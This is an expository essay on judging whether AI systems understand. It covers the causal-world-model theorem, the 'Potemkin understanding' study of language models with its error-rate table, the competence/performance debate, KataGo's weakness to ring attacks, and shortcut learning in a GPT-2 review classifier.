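In one setting, behaviour alone reveals something about what a system has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to cope with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables tend to go together and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

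The shifts in the theorem are what they call local interventions. Each changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, such as moving every object in an image ten pixels to the left. The theorem also uses mixtures, which apply one intervention in some share of cases and another in the rest. An agent's regret is how much it loses on average compared with the best possible policy,

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

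where $U$ is the score, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the best one.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. A small example shows how. A doctor has to say whether a patient is ill without examining anyone, and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Let $q$ be the unknown share of people who are ill after receiving a certain treatment, when a hospital gives it regardless of their condition. Now imagine wards where a share $r$ of the patients have had the treatment and the rest are certainly ill. The share of ill patients on a ward is

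$$(1-r)+rq.$$

A perfect doctor answers "ill" when this is above one half and "healthy" when it is below. If her answer switches at $r=0.625$, then $0.375+0.625q=0.5$, so $q=0.2$, meaning that 20% of treated people are ill. Suppose we then replace the treated patients with people from whom the hospital withheld the treatment. If she now switches at $r\approx0.833$, then 40% of untreated people are ill. We can therefore infer from her answers alone that the treatment halves the rate of illness.

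Real agents aren't perfect, so suppose the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1. From her switch at $r=0.625$, we can then infer only that between 45% and 55% of that ward was ill, which puts $q$ between 0.12 and 0.28. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a small regret bound $\delta$, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under these shifts.

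The theorem has several restrictions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables in its environment. That is far more than any test in the earlier cases covered. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would imply some causal knowledge, but less of it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on which its score depends. This covers classifying an image but leaves out Go, sliding puzzles and the ARC games. They think the proof could be extended.
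- The best decision must depend on how common different situations are. Otherwise one policy would be best everywhere, and an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where a variable affects the outcome but never the average score.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This doesn't weaken the result, since an agent that can cope without being told could ignore the information.

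Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. They are right to put the word in quotation marks, because they prove that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, so that an outsider could extract one, but not that the agent stores or consults anything like it. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem, and Freeborn would call that memorisation. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board gave better evidence than the theorem about how a model works, though weaker evidence about how far its skill extends.

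If an agent fails badly under one of these shifts, the theorem no longer guarantees that it has a full causal model, but it may still know a great deal about the variables the shift left alone. The theorem does imply that no learner can count on becoming this robust from data that fit more than one causal model, unless it has further information or assumptions.

### Exams written for people

A school exam includes only a few of the questions a teacher could ask, yet we take a good mark as a sign of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people but may not work for language models.

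Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example or statement as valid or invalid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus in the same way every time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

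Keystones are questions about a concept chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must understand it. An exam built on them is also a valid test for language models if models may interpret the concept in exactly the same ways as people. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

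To measure how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce its own and edit others. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example and later judged which it was. The published scores for classification and self-judgement are double the error rate, so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the error rates themselves.

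| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

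These models were clearly better at defining concepts than at using them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so they did not test whether humans show the same pattern. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for game theory, where a student may well recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to construct an example. In psychology, the models had to match experts' judgements of online forum posts about whether the writer was overreacting, and reasonable people might disagree with some of those judgements.

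Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that a single definition is too weak a keystone. They simulated stricter keystones, which also required correct answers to several classification questions, and report only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also got all ten further questions right. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would do that only $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ of the time.

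This points to a problem in the framework, which represents a person or a model by a fixed function, so a single wrong answer means that $f\neq f^*$. By that standard, a poet who miscounts a syllable in a haiku doesn't understand the form. We would normally call this a slip rather than a misconception, but the measured rates don't distinguish between the two.

The same problem affects Mancoridis and colleagues' second method, in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and then grades its own answers. Claude once correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. On average, about 31% of the grades were wrong. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes, but it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted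 itself in about 1.5% of cases on the simpler test of its own examples, but 33% of its grades were wrong on the self-grading test, so the two methods can't both be measuring the same general incoherence.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the name "Potemkin" because a Potemkin village has nothing behind the front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the error. The failure to write the rhyme doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary mechanism or had one that something else overrode. "Illusion" is therefore too strong, although someone who wanted a poem would have been right not to rely on the explanation.

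A score on an exam written for people supports a conclusion about a model only to the extent that the model's mistakes fall into patterns the exam can detect. This argument doesn't depend on the measured rates or on these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

### From failure to no understanding

Linguists have long separated competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what she actually says, which can suffer when she is tired or loses track of a long sentence. She may make a grammatical mistake even though she knows the rule. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) argue that people make this distinction more readily for each other than for machines. They call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it. One is overlooking obstacles that prevent a capable model from showing what it can do. The other is dismissing a model's method as incompetent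 because it isn't the one a person would use.

Queloz and Beckmann list several such obstacles. A case may fail to activate a mechanism that could handle it. The model may activate the right mechanism but apply it to the wrong thing, as when the taxi model lost track of its position on a mostly accurate map. The model may not be able to do enough computation before answering, which writing out steps can remedy. Or less reliable mechanisms may outweigh a good one. In one study of models that had to balance brackets, strengthening the reliable components raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Other researchers found that a model could evaluate an argument by its logical form but, like people, was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations.

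This reasoning can excuse any failure, so that no failure would count as evidence that a model lacks a competence. The excuse can be tested by naming the obstacle, removing it without supplying the missing skill, and checking whether the failure goes away. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test. Astra's score rose sharply when its reasoning was preserved, even though this gave it no information about the games.

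It then matters which system has the competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, and Freeborn likewise credits understanding to the whole working system, not just the network. On that view, Astra understood the games better with its memory intact than without it, even though the weights were the same. Similarly, a person who can't form new memories would struggle to learn a game.

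The taxi model is a harder case. Beckmann and colleagues improved its routes by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, and took this as evidence that its map was sound. But they had to supply the correct intersection themselves, and keeping track of where the taxi is seems to be part of knowing your way around a city. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model had a map more strongly than the claim that it understood how to get across Manhattan.

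KataGo's trouble with rings is better evidence of a missing skill. More search and training on more rings made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop new attacks. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different kind of network, which had the same weakness. No test can rule out that something else kept KataGo from using a skill it had, but after several plausible remedies have failed, the burden of proof is on those who say it had the skill all along.

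### From success to understanding

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but it was responding to small, unintended movements of the people asking the questions. Its answers were right and the questioners weren't cheating, but the test didn't distinguish doing arithmetic from responding to those movements. Mitchell uses the horse as a warning about tests of AI.

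Networks can pass tests in the same way. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with favourable or unfavourable reviews. It classified reviews reliably, but when the researchers swapped in the name of an actor associated with the opposite verdict, the classification often flipped.

A correct answer is better evidence of understanding when the likely shortcuts would have given a different answer. The evidence is stronger still when an experimenter changes the model's internal representation and the output changes to match, as happened with Othello-GPT's representation of the board and Claude's representation of preeclampsia. Neither kind of evidence shows that a model understands a whole subject. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same small group of 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions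 such as which month comes eight months after June. It converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. This is evidence that the model has a fairly general ability to add, since the same mechanism works on several kinds of problem. It doesn't show that the model can explain addition or follow a prescribed method.

We usually skip these checks with people. If a student explains long division well, we expect her to be able to do it, because in our experience the two abilities tend to go together. This expectation is imperfect even for people, who often believe they understand a familiar mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. The link is weaker in language models. Claude, for example, described carrying the one when it had done the sum another way. We can therefore ask a model for evidence we wouldn't demand from a student without being biased, provided our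 reason is this weaker link. Concluding that Claude can't add just because its method differs from the one taught in school would be a bias.
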